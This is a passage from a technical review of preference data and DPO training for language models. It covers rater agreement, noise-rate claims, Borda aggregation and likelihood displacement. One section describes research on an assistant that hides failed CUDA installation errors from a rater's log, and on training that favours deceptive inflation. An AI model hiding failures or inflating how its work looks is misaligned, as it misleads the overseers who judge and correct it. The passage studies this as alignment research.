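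Two later papers compare people with judge models. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares three sources of labels for 209 pairs of answers from one model: in-house experts with several rounds of training, members of the public, and a system built mainly on GPT-4. Each could also label a pair as equal. *TaP* (2025) measures agreement on 300 prompts, each with answers from two different models.

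| Source | Who labelled the same items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Researchers and other researchers, four options | about 60% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Researchers and paid raters, four options | 38% or 46%, depending on the task |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Researchers and other researchers | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Researchers and paid raters | 77% |
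| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Researchers and paid raters | about 63% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, 2024 | GPT-4 system and trained experts, three options | 64% |
| *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, 2024 | GPT-4 system and members of the public, three options | 44% |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Human raters and other human raters | nearly 80% |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Judge models and other judge models | over 90% |

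These percentages aren't directly comparable. Two people guessing at random would agree a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. By that standard, 44% is very weak agreement, and 63% on pairs isn't much better. Agreement also depends on the prompts, since almost everyone agrees when one answer is gibberish.

Stiennon and colleagues' paid raters agreed with the researchers at least as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The training succeeded in teaching the raters the researchers' standard, but it would have produced the same high agreement if that standard had been wrong.

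Some papers report a kappa instead of a percentage, to correct for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce. *Diverging Preferences* uses a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and reports 0.389 for HelpSteer2 and 0.268 for MultiPref. Four people compare each pair in MultiPref, and the paper classifies about 39% of these pairs as ones on which preferences diverge. Most requests in both datasets come from real users, and these requests tend to be more open-ended than test questions.

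There is some evidence from outside preference data for replacing paid raters with judge models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared language models with crowd workers on text-coding tasks from 14 papers, in which a rater assigns each text to a category. Language models agreed with human coders better than crowd workers did, averaging 0.329 against 0.199 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. This result may not carry over to preference labels, because sorting texts into categories that a researcher has defined is a narrower job than deciding which of two answers is better.

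The high agreement among judge models in *TaP* is also weaker evidence that the labels are correct than it looks, because developers train different models on much the same text, and often on one another's output. Two judges that both score short answers too low will agree on the wrong label for the LaVern Baker example.

### Checking five datasets with a reward model

Djuhera and colleagues tried to check five public preference datasets at scale without hiring raters: TuluDPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2, Code-Preference-Pairs and ORPO (a mixture of 44,218 pairs from several public sources). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model sorted every prompt by topic and rated its difficulty and clarity. FsfairX, a smaller reward model built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then scored the chosen and rejected completions in each pair, and the researchers counted how often the chosen one scored higher.

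In TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the reward model agreed with only 70–80% of the labels. It agreed more often with the labels in Code-Preference-Pairs, where a planted bug makes the worse completion easier to spot. In HelpSteer2, it usually gave the two completions nearly equal scores, so many of the disagreements there involve near-ties.

FsfairX, which Djuhera and colleagues call independent, was trained on data that included both UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. It was therefore used to check many of the labels it had been trained on, some of which also appear in TuluDPO. This probably raised its agreement with them. FsfairX may also have picked up GPT-4's tendencies as a judge, which would lower its agreement with the human labels in HelpSteer2. Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, Skywork. The score gaps had a similar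 overall distribution, though Skywork more often favoured the rejected completion by a wide margin.

The agreement figures can't separate labelling errors from reward model errors, so they don't establish the paper's conclusion that misordered pairs are common. If the labels are all correct and the reward model picks the better completion 75% of the time, agreement will be 75%. Agreement will be almost the same if the reward model is right 90% of the time and the labels 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. The two then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$ of pairs.

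Training results are better evidence that some of the disputed labels do harm. Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on all of HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, and separately on only the pairs where the reward model agreed with the label. Dropping the disputed pairs raised the average benchmark score by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.4 for Qwen. Keeping only pairs with a large gap in reward score lowered it by 1.1 and 0.7 points. So agreement with the label was a more useful filter than the size of the gap. But the gains are small, and most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or coding, so they are weak evidence about whether the models became safer or more honest.

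Filtering worked better when combined with selecting for clear prompts, removing duplicates and adjusting the balance of topics. The resulting mixture, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and raised the Llama model's average from 54.0 to 56.0.

Agreement with the reward model was a poor guide to which dataset was most useful. About 20–30% of TuluDPO's labels disagreed with the reward model, yet training on it raised the Llama model's average score almost four points above the starting model's. Code-Preference-Pairs had the fewest such disagreements but left the average almost unchanged, because losses elsewhere offset the gains in coding. This suggests that a dataset covering many topics can be more useful than a single-topic one even when its labels are less certain.

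### Where the 20–40% estimate comes from

Papers on noisy preference data often begin by citing a high noise rate. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which presents a training method for unreliable labels, cites seven works to support its statement that many studies have observed noise levels of 20–40%, whether the raters are people or language models. Liu and colleagues write that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets and cite four of those seven works.

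The cited works measure different things:

- Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, set the noise rate themselves and tested how much it damaged training. The rates in those experiments are a choice by the authors, so they can't show how noisy real datasets are.
- Zheng and colleagues (2023), who introduced the MT-Bench test and Chatbot Arena, compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's and found agreement above 80%, about the same as between two people.
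- *RLAIF* (2023) and the UltraFeedback paper (2023) also compare a judge model's preferences with human ones.
- *SLiC-HF* (2023) and the Llama 2 report (2023) give the accuracy of trained ranking or reward models, meaning how often they put a pair in the same order as a human rater.
- Munos and colleagues (2023) mainly propose a way to train on a model of pairwise preferences.

The comparisons on this list measure agreement, usually between a person and a model. They imply 20–40% noise only if every disagreement counts as a wrong label. This assumption is especially odd for the reward models, because a poorly trained reward model would make its own training data look noisier.

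Liang and colleagues also give a different range, 20–30%, later in the same paper, citing only Gao and colleagues. They use it to explain why discarding 20% or 30% of the pairs worked better than discarding 10%. Another possible explanation is that some of the pairs their method discards, which are those with the highest loss, are correctly labelled but too ambiguous or difficult to help.

The true error rate could still be 20% in some datasets. But researchers now routinely flip 20% or 40% of the labels in experiments and treat the result as realistic, and the studies behind those figures don't justify that.

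### Why disagreement is not an error rate

Take the most favourable case, in which every pair has a right answer and two raters make independent mistakes at the same rate $e$. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

$$d=2e(1-e).$$

If two raters make errors independently and at the same rate, each is wrong on about 11% of pairs when they disagree on 20%, and about 28% when they disagree on 40%. Treating the disagreement rate as each rater's error rate therefore overstates the error, by almost a factor of two in the 20% case.

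The formula fails if the raters make the same mistakes. They could agree on every pair and still be wrong on a third of them. Low disagreement rules out many careless mistakes but can't rule out a shared bias or a wrong definition.

Many pairs also have no right answer, because one person wants a short summary and another wants the details. Liu and colleagues consider this the main difference between preference labels and older kinds of labelling, such as naming the object in a photograph. If 70% of people prefer the first completion and 30% the second, two careful raters drawn at random will disagree $2\times0.7\times0.3=42\%$ of the time. Neither has made an error, so better raters would not reduce this figure, which is already above the 20–40% range for noise.

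For such a pair, the Bradley–Terry model treats the 30% as random variation around a single pair of scores. That may not be a fair description of people who want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) claims that many raters have no settled preference to report, which would be a separate problem.

Measuring an error rate requires a way to find the right answer without relying on another opinion. For code, a developer can run both programs, and the retirement question can be answered with simple arithmetic. Much alignment data can't be checked this way, so an audit like the one of HH-RLHF has to rely on a second rater or model, which may also be wrong.

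## What the labels "chosen" and "rejected" assume

A label can be wrong only if the pair has a correct label, and DPO assumes that every pair has one. It also assumes that the rater had a preference, that this preference represents other people's, that the rater saw everything relevant, and that the chosen completion is worth training the model toward. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the rater follows the instructions perfectly.

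### Raters without a preference

In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many had no opinion but replied anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that alignment data contains both non-attitudes and constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. A constructed preference is real at that moment, but rewording the question can produce a different one.

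They looked for both in PRISM, where people score chatbot replies out of 100, and PluriHarms, where people score prompts for harmfulness on a similar scale. PRISM contained 683 cases of one person scoring two near-identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. For the median rater, the rate was 56%, presumably because most of the cases came from a few raters who scored more consistently.

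In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 to non-attitudes, because they saw nothing in the content to have a preference about, and 14 to constructed preferences. In one of those 14, a person scored the same noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers relied on their own judgement to classify the cases and had selected only inconsistent ones, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

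PluriHarms compared raters' harm scores for three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to mean the same thing. In 17% of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power by adjusting boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. Three pairs are a small sample of possible wordings, but a stable view of harm seems unlikely to produce those two scores.

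The more consistent half of the raters also scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A ceiling effect could explain part of this, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The reversals don't establish that the consistent raters were right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters produces a better reward model.

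Both datasets contain scores, though, and a preference pair only requires someone to choose the better of two replies. Someone who scores a reply 87 one day and 54 another may still prefer it to a worse reply on both days. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

Some inconsistency in a rater's choices is also harmless, because the Bradley–Terry model treats choices as probabilistic. If a rater picks A over B 75% of the time, the model learns a score gap of $\log 3$, about 1.1. If a rater has no preference and picks each half the time, it learns equal scores. But learning these gaps takes many labels on similar pairs. If a rater picks at random between two greetings and the pair is labelled only once, DPO trains the language model to favour the greeting that was picked.

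Collecting more labels doesn't help when raters' preferences depend on the wording, because the same wording sways raters the same way each time. Showing raters some items twice would at least expose the worst inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items adds $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Repeating items would not catch raters who interpret "helpful" differently from one another but consistently, for example as informative or as emotionally supportive.

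### One ranking for many people

Raters with settled preferences may still want different things, and most preference datasets give the training procedure no information about who chose what. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that influences a label but isn't part of the model's input. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from well-off families. The well-off applicants would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so most labels favour answers that leave the grants out. The chatbot learns to mention them less, which harms the students who need them far more than it benefits the others.

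A single set of scores has to settle such conflicts somehow. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that fitting the Bradley–Terry model settles them by Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. The Borda count of a completion $y$ is the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative $z$:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y\text{ beats }z)\big].$$

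Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Take one prompt, assume unlimited labels, and let each completion have whatever score fits best. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to every score is zero, which gives

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so the completion with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove the corresponding result for DPO in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. With enough data, DPO raises the probability of the completion with the highest Borda count by the largest factor relative to the reference model.

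Suppose 60% of raters rank three completions A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and always beats C, for an average of 70%. C averages 20%. B has the highest Borda count, so it gets the highest score, even though most raters prefer A.

If raters compare each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are 0 for C, 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. They reproduce the raters' choices poorly:

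| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The winner also depends on how often C appears. If raters compare completions drawn at random, and a completion drawn against itself counts as a tie, then B's Borda count exceeds A's by $0.5c-0.1$, where $c$ is C's share of the draws. A therefore comes first when C makes up less than a fifth of the draws, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed and none of them ranks C first.

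Shirali and colleagues show that this dependence remains even with unlimited data. It matters in practice because language models can produce many paraphrases of one answer. Halpern and colleagues point out that the number of paraphrases reflects how a developer sampled and filtered the completions as much as what people prefer.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which changes the result again. A then beats both B and C, and B beats C, so A comes first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks completions by how many majority contests they win. So a developer can choose between A and B, perhaps without realising it, by deciding whether to keep the individual votes.

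Whether A should win is debatable, because forty per cent of raters rank it last, while everyone ranks B first or second. Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers like B, and critics complain that this leads it to favour bland ones. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. DPO would favour medium summaries, although long and short ones each have a higher average value to users.

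Preference labels don't record how strong each preference is, so they can't be used to determine whether the strong preferences should prevail. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. The ranking learned from comparisons does match the ranking by average value if raters' values are spread around the average in the same way for every completion. The Pell Grants example doesn't meet that condition, because a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that weighting people by the strength of their preferences is also risky, because those with the most extreme preferences would have the most influence.

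Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win.

Hidden context can arise without any difference between people. A model trained on both parts of HH-RLHF, for example, gets no information about whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and another on the whole. They measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which people write to get around a chatbot's safety training. The helpfulness model did so 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4%, and the combined model 25%. On ordinary prompts, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer, while the combined model picked it 68% of the time.

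They propose predicting a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. Conflicting labels should give a helpful but harmful answer a wide range. When they judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, the best version preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time and was 66% accurate on helpfulness. Without that rule, the same model preferred the harmful answer 32% of the time, which was worse than the ordinary single-score model.

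This method needs a reward model, so it doesn't carry over directly to DPO. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to DPO that uses a second label from the same rater alongside each pair. To use it, developers have to record which labels came from the same rater.

### What the rater can't see

Raters can agree on a label and still be wrong if they are all missing the same fact. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs graphics drivers and CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. The rater sees only a log of the commands' output. The CUDA installation fails in two attempts, but in one of them the assistant redirects the error messages away from the log. The rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install CUDA, and may prefer the cleaner log.

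Suppose that leaving CUDA alone is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6, because the user also loses the error message. A rater who thinks there is a 20% chance that a clean log hides a failure values it at −1.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rater picks the hidden failure over the visible one with probability $\sigma(3.8)$, about 98%. A rater would be more likely to pick the log that shows the failure only if they were more than about 83% sure that the clean log hid one.

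This rater is neither careless nor biased, and a second rater with the same log and the same suspicions would usually make the same choice. Training on such labels favours whatever behaviour looks best to raters. Lang and colleagues prove that when the behaviour that looks best differs from the behaviour that is best, the trained behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Their proof assumes that the rater always sees the same thing when the same events occur. They also extend the argument to DPO.

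Deceptive inflation means making raters overestimate the work by more than they would if the assistant did what was best. The model doesn't have to intend this effect for the term to apply. Overjustification means doing worse work to stop raters from underestimating it. In Lang and colleagues' example, an assistant prints a long installation log that the user would rather not see, because a sceptical rater who saw no log would assume the assistant had skipped the installation.

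Developers could show raters more by paying for full inspections of some outputs and using cheaper, partial views for the rest. They could also let raters question the model about what it did, but this only helps if raters can trust its answers.

Lang and colleagues also tried building the rater's beliefs into the training method. In three of four simulated cases where standard training led to the wrong action, this method led to the right one, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. The method requires knowing what the rater believes about the unseen events, which they knew here because the rater was simulated. Even knowing those beliefs isn't always enough, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The labels therefore can't be used to work out how much the rater would object to the suppression.

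Plain text hides fewer events from a rater, but the rater can still lack the facts needed to judge it. On the retirement question, a rater who doesn't check the interest calculation is in much the same position as one who reads the incomplete log.

### Two bad completions

A label can correctly identify the better of two completions even when both are bad. If both installations fail, the honest log is better, but the user still doesn't have CUDA. The two wrong answers to the "Jim Dandy" question in UltraFeedback would make a pair with "Cher" as the chosen completion. SFT on chosen completions would teach the model to answer "Cher". DPO would teach it to favour "Cher" over the other wrong answer, but wouldn't train it toward the correct answer, LaVern Baker.

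Even unlimited comparisons can't show whether the answers to a prompt are good or bad in absolute terms, because Bradley–Terry probabilities stay the same when every score for that prompt shifts by the same amount. Three terrible answers can therefore produce the same labels as three excellent ones. This limit also matters when both answers in a pair are refusals, which the next section covers.

This loses nothing when choosing among answers to a single prompt, because adding the same constant to every answer's score doesn't change which answer is best. The data arguably only needs to include good answers and compare them with bad ones, but developers have to make sure that it does. If raters compare bad answers only with worse ones, and good answers only with each other, the labels don't establish which group is better. If the starting model can't produce a good answer to some prompt, comparing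 its attempts won't supply one.

The label-swapping step in *Suan* doesn't help when both completions are unsafe. Detecting such a pair requires an absolute judgement of each completion. HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback contain absolute scores, so a developer could drop pairs in which both completions score below some threshold. Converting the scores into "chosen" and "rejected" labels loses this information.

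Ghafouri and colleagues found that absolute scores are unstable. One person gave the same greeting both 10 and 100, scores that would fall on opposite sides of almost any threshold. For routine content like greetings, the researchers suggest asking only whether a reply is acceptable. Raters comparing two completions could answer this question too, by choosing the better one and then saying whether it is good enough to use.

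### Preferences or norms

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that satisfying raters' preferences may be the wrong goal even if those preferences are stable and the raters see everything relevant and compare only good answers. People form preferences from their values, their circumstances and the norms around them, and those preferences shift as people learn and reflect. Some preferences are adaptations to oppressive conditions, and some are momentary, angry desires to hurt another person. Deciding which preferences an assistant should serve therefore requires a standard other than preference. The paper proposes that the people affected negotiate norms suited to the system's role, such as those of a good assistant.

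Some argue that preference labels already work partly as judgments against a standard. Developers usually ask raters which answer follows the instructions better or does less harm, rather than which one they would personally enjoy, and the rater judges how well each answer meets that standard. On this reading, "chosen" means "closer to the standard", and preferences are only evidence about what the standard requires.

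The label can depend on which question raters answer. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. If developers ask instead whether a model should do this, the interests of copyright holders count as well, perhaps enough to justify a veto. The question also affects who should do the labelling. If most raters don't notice some form of discrimination, a majority vote on harmfulness will miss it, and the people it affects are likely to be better judges.

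Other critics focus on how preferences change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes preference data as a snapshot that the deployed model keeps following while people and norms change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a system could satisfy people's expressed preferences by shaping what they come to want, and that measuring preference satisfaction wouldn't distinguish this from respecting their choices.

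Norms also involve reasons, which a label doesn't record. Two completions usually differ in many ways, and the Bradley–Terry model doesn't specify which differences a person would care about. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model list a few considerations that plausibly drive choices in an area, such as privacy in moral dilemmas. Restricting a preference model to these considerations improved its predictions of individuals' choices about moral dilemmas and films. Letting participants correct the reasons the model had inferred could improve the predictions further. The experiments didn't use the result to fine-tune a language model.

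Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference scores for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people can usually say how much comfort they would give up to save an hour, and a single score can represent that. For society as a whole, the main argument for combining preferences comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. By this theorem, if everyone's preferences and the AI's satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does, then the AI must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

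Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people often have no settled ranking between very different options, and that comparing utilities across people needs a justification Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide. His argument gives DPO little support anyway, because preference pairs from people who disagree produce a Borda ranking, which can differ from a ranking by summed utility.

The stronger case for preferences is practical. Halpern and colleagues observe that people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at specifying it, which is a large part of why developers collect comparisons. Written principles don't remove disagreement either, because whoever writes them still has to combine different people's views and decide which principle takes priority when principles conflict.

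Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that people often endorse abstract principles they have never thought about, and that support might differ between "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". They propose testing this with paired wordings but don't report doing so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the content of the norms to negotiation, so a developer who accepts their argument still has to decide whose standards to write into the raters' instructions.

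## When correct labels still produce the wrong behaviour

DPO can make a model behave worse even when raters have a settled preference, see everything relevant and choose a completion worth imitating. More careful raters would not help in these cases, because the problem lies in how training uses the labels.

### How a chosen completion loses probability

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected completions, so the chosen completion can become less likely during training. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. A toy version of their experiment with "No" and "Never" shows where the lost probability can go.

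Suppose a log-linear model has three possible answers and describes each with two features. One measures how affirmative the answer is: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The other measures emphasis: 1 for "Never" and 0 for the rest. The label correctly prefers "No" to "Never", so the feature difference is

$$v=(-1,0)-(-2,1)=(1,-1).$$

Training therefore makes the model more affirmative and less emphatic. Moving the coefficients a distance $t$ along $v$ changes the score of "No" by $-t$, "Never" by $-3t$ and "Yes" by $+t$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the probabilities and the loss change as follows:

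| $t$ | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.004 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.0001 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The loss falls throughout training, but the model ends up answering "Yes". Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes it towards less negative answers, and "Yes" is less negative than either. If every answer had its own independent score, training would raise the score of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave that of "Yes" unchanged, so "No" would become more probable. The displacement comes from features that the answers share, and answers in a real language model share many features.

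Earlier researchers had noticed that the probability of chosen answers can fall during training, and attributed this to limited model capacity, long answers, large datasets or the initial SFT stage. Some also analysed the effect mathematically in simpler settings, such as linear models. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt with one-token answers and showed that most of the proposed causes are not necessary. The chosen token's probability still fell by at least 0.21 in every run, across three models.

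Some of these falls were harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the notable gains were in variants such as a lower-case "yes". When it was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the text that gains is as good as the chosen completion, and catastrophic if it is much worse.

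### Training that was meant to strengthen refusal

The same thing happened in a more realistic setting. Razin and colleagues took Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two models that already refused most harmful requests, and tried to make them refuse more. They used unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal. Each model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal was always preferred to an answer that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the preferred one.

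After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on prompts that weren't used in training. A trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this, because the training didn't target helpfulness.

Both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Because the two answers in such a pair are similar, like "No" and "Never", training the model away from the rejected refusal also trains it away from much of what makes the chosen answer a refusal. Compliant answers can then become more likely. Results were similar when the preferred answer was picked at random in pairs where both answers refused or both complied, so the reward model's choices weren't the cause.

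Refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which both answers complied with an unsafe request. This is less surprising, since even the chosen answer complied. But the chosen answers became less probable here too, so the model was not simply learning to imitate them.

### Measuring which pairs are risky

Razin and colleagues derived a score for predicting which pairs cause displacement. At each token, a language model computes a vector called a hidden embedding, from which it predicts the next token. Let $H_c$ be the sum of these vectors over the chosen completion and $H_r$ the sum over the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

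$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-\lVert H_c\rVert^2.$$

The first term approximates how much probability the chosen completion loses when training pushes the rejected completion down. The second approximates how much the chosen completion gains when training pushes it up. If $H_c=(3,1)$ and $H_r=(3,2)$, the score is $11-10=1$, and the pair is risky. If $H_r=(1,3)$ instead, the score is $6-10=-4$. The score is an approximation that needs testing, because the derivation treats the hidden embeddings as freely adjustable and replaces varying coefficients with ones.

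CHES predicted displacement well in tests on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the chosen completions' probability always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one completion into the other did not predict displacement, so a pair can be risky even when its two answers are worded differently.

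CHES also tends to be higher when the rejected completion is longer, because a longer completion adds more vectors to the sum and they mostly point in similar directions. Razin and colleagues used a version that corrects for length to filter the refusal data. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores made refusals rise instead of fall. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rates dropped again.

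Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the fall in refusals, but raised them less than filtering did. A separate set of answers, written by a variety of models and labelled by people, caused no displacement. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores, so a developer could probably avoid much of the problem by building such pairs from the start instead of discarding 95% of the data.

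Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO usually has this effect. DPO has made many models better at following instructions, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting. Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering would help with instruction following.

### Later evidence on displacement

Other researchers have since found that chosen completions can lose probability under DPO, and that the decline can persist. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual completions over four passes through the training data. Of the chosen completions that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three. *Rethinking DPO* trained a small Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes, far more than usual. The combined probability of the chosen and rejected completions fell,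 so the model must have given more probability to text outside the pair.

Some reports of displacement are weaker evidence than they seem. *ACPO* (2026) describes displacement in a model that handles both images and text. The chosen completion's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times its log-ratio to the reference model, rose early in training and then declined to about +2. Because the reward was still positive, the completion was more likely than before training, so this was not displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

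Researchers also have more than one explanation for where the probability goes. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the rejected completion's probability moves probability toward whichever other response is already most likely under the model. This could fit the refusal experiment if a compliant answer was the most likely alternative to the rejected refusal. Razin and colleagues' theory instead explains the shift by which answers share features with the difference between the two completions.

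When DPO lowers the probability of the chosen answer, the consequences depend on the task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning. A mathematics problem has few correct answers, so the lost probability is less likely to shift to another good one.

Displacement can't explain every loss of ability, though. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied DPO with an added SFT term that largely stopped the chosen completions from becoming less likely. The model still got worse at tasks outside the training target. The experiment did not test whether displacement would have appeared without the SFT term.

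### Repairing the loss

An SFT term is the simplest repair, but its weight is hard to set. *Rethinking DPO* writes the combined loss as $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$, which gives the upward push on the chosen completion a total weight of

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\alpha.$$

With the common settings of $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the DPO part contributes 0.05 at the start, compared with 1 from the SFT part, and the imbalance grows as the margin increases. In the 100-pass Qwen experiment, this loss pushed the chosen completions toward a probability of 1 and moved the model far from the reference. A much smaller $\alpha$ may not prevent displacement.

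DPO-Positive, an earlier method, adds a penalty only when the chosen completion becomes less likely than under the reference model. It made the chosen completions more likely in the Qwen experiment. In a toy task in *Rethinking DPO*, however, it barely raised the probability of one chosen answer and, like ordinary DPO, sometimes made answers outside the pair more likely.

The paper's own repair, bounded DPO, limits how much training can gain by suppressing the rejected completion. It replaces that completion's probability in the margin with a mixture:

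$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_r\mid x)=\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x).$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, the mixture can't fall below half the reference probability. If $\beta=0.1$, reducing the rejected completion's probability to zero therefore adds at most $0.1\times\log 2$, about 0.07, to the margin. Any further improvement has to come from the chosen completion. For a single pair, if the loss never rises above its starting value, the chosen completion must keep at least half its original probability, so that probability can still fall considerably but can't collapse.

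On a test of instruction following, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 74.3 with bounded DPO, 73.5 with DPO plus an SFT term, and 72.7 with ordinary DPO. These scores come from single runs, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proposes SquaredPO, which increases the effective $\beta$ for a chosen completion that is losing probability, pulling it back toward the reference model. Of the chosen completions whose probability fell in the first pass, only 4.21% kept falling in every later pass, but this figure doesn't show how many fell in the first pass.

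Preventing displacement also doesn't guarantee a better model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after Li corrected for the number of comparisons.

### When the reference model prefers the rejected completion

DPO measures progress from the reference model, but what users see depends only on the trained model's own probabilities. Suppose the reference model makes the bad retirement advice about 20 times as probable as the sound advice. The log-probability gap, chosen minus rejected, is then $\Delta_{\text{ref}}=-3$. If training raises this gap to $\Delta_\theta=-1$, the bad advice is still 2.7 times as probable. With $\beta$ at 1, the margin is nevertheless

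$$m=\beta(\Delta_\theta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})=-1-(-3)=2,$$

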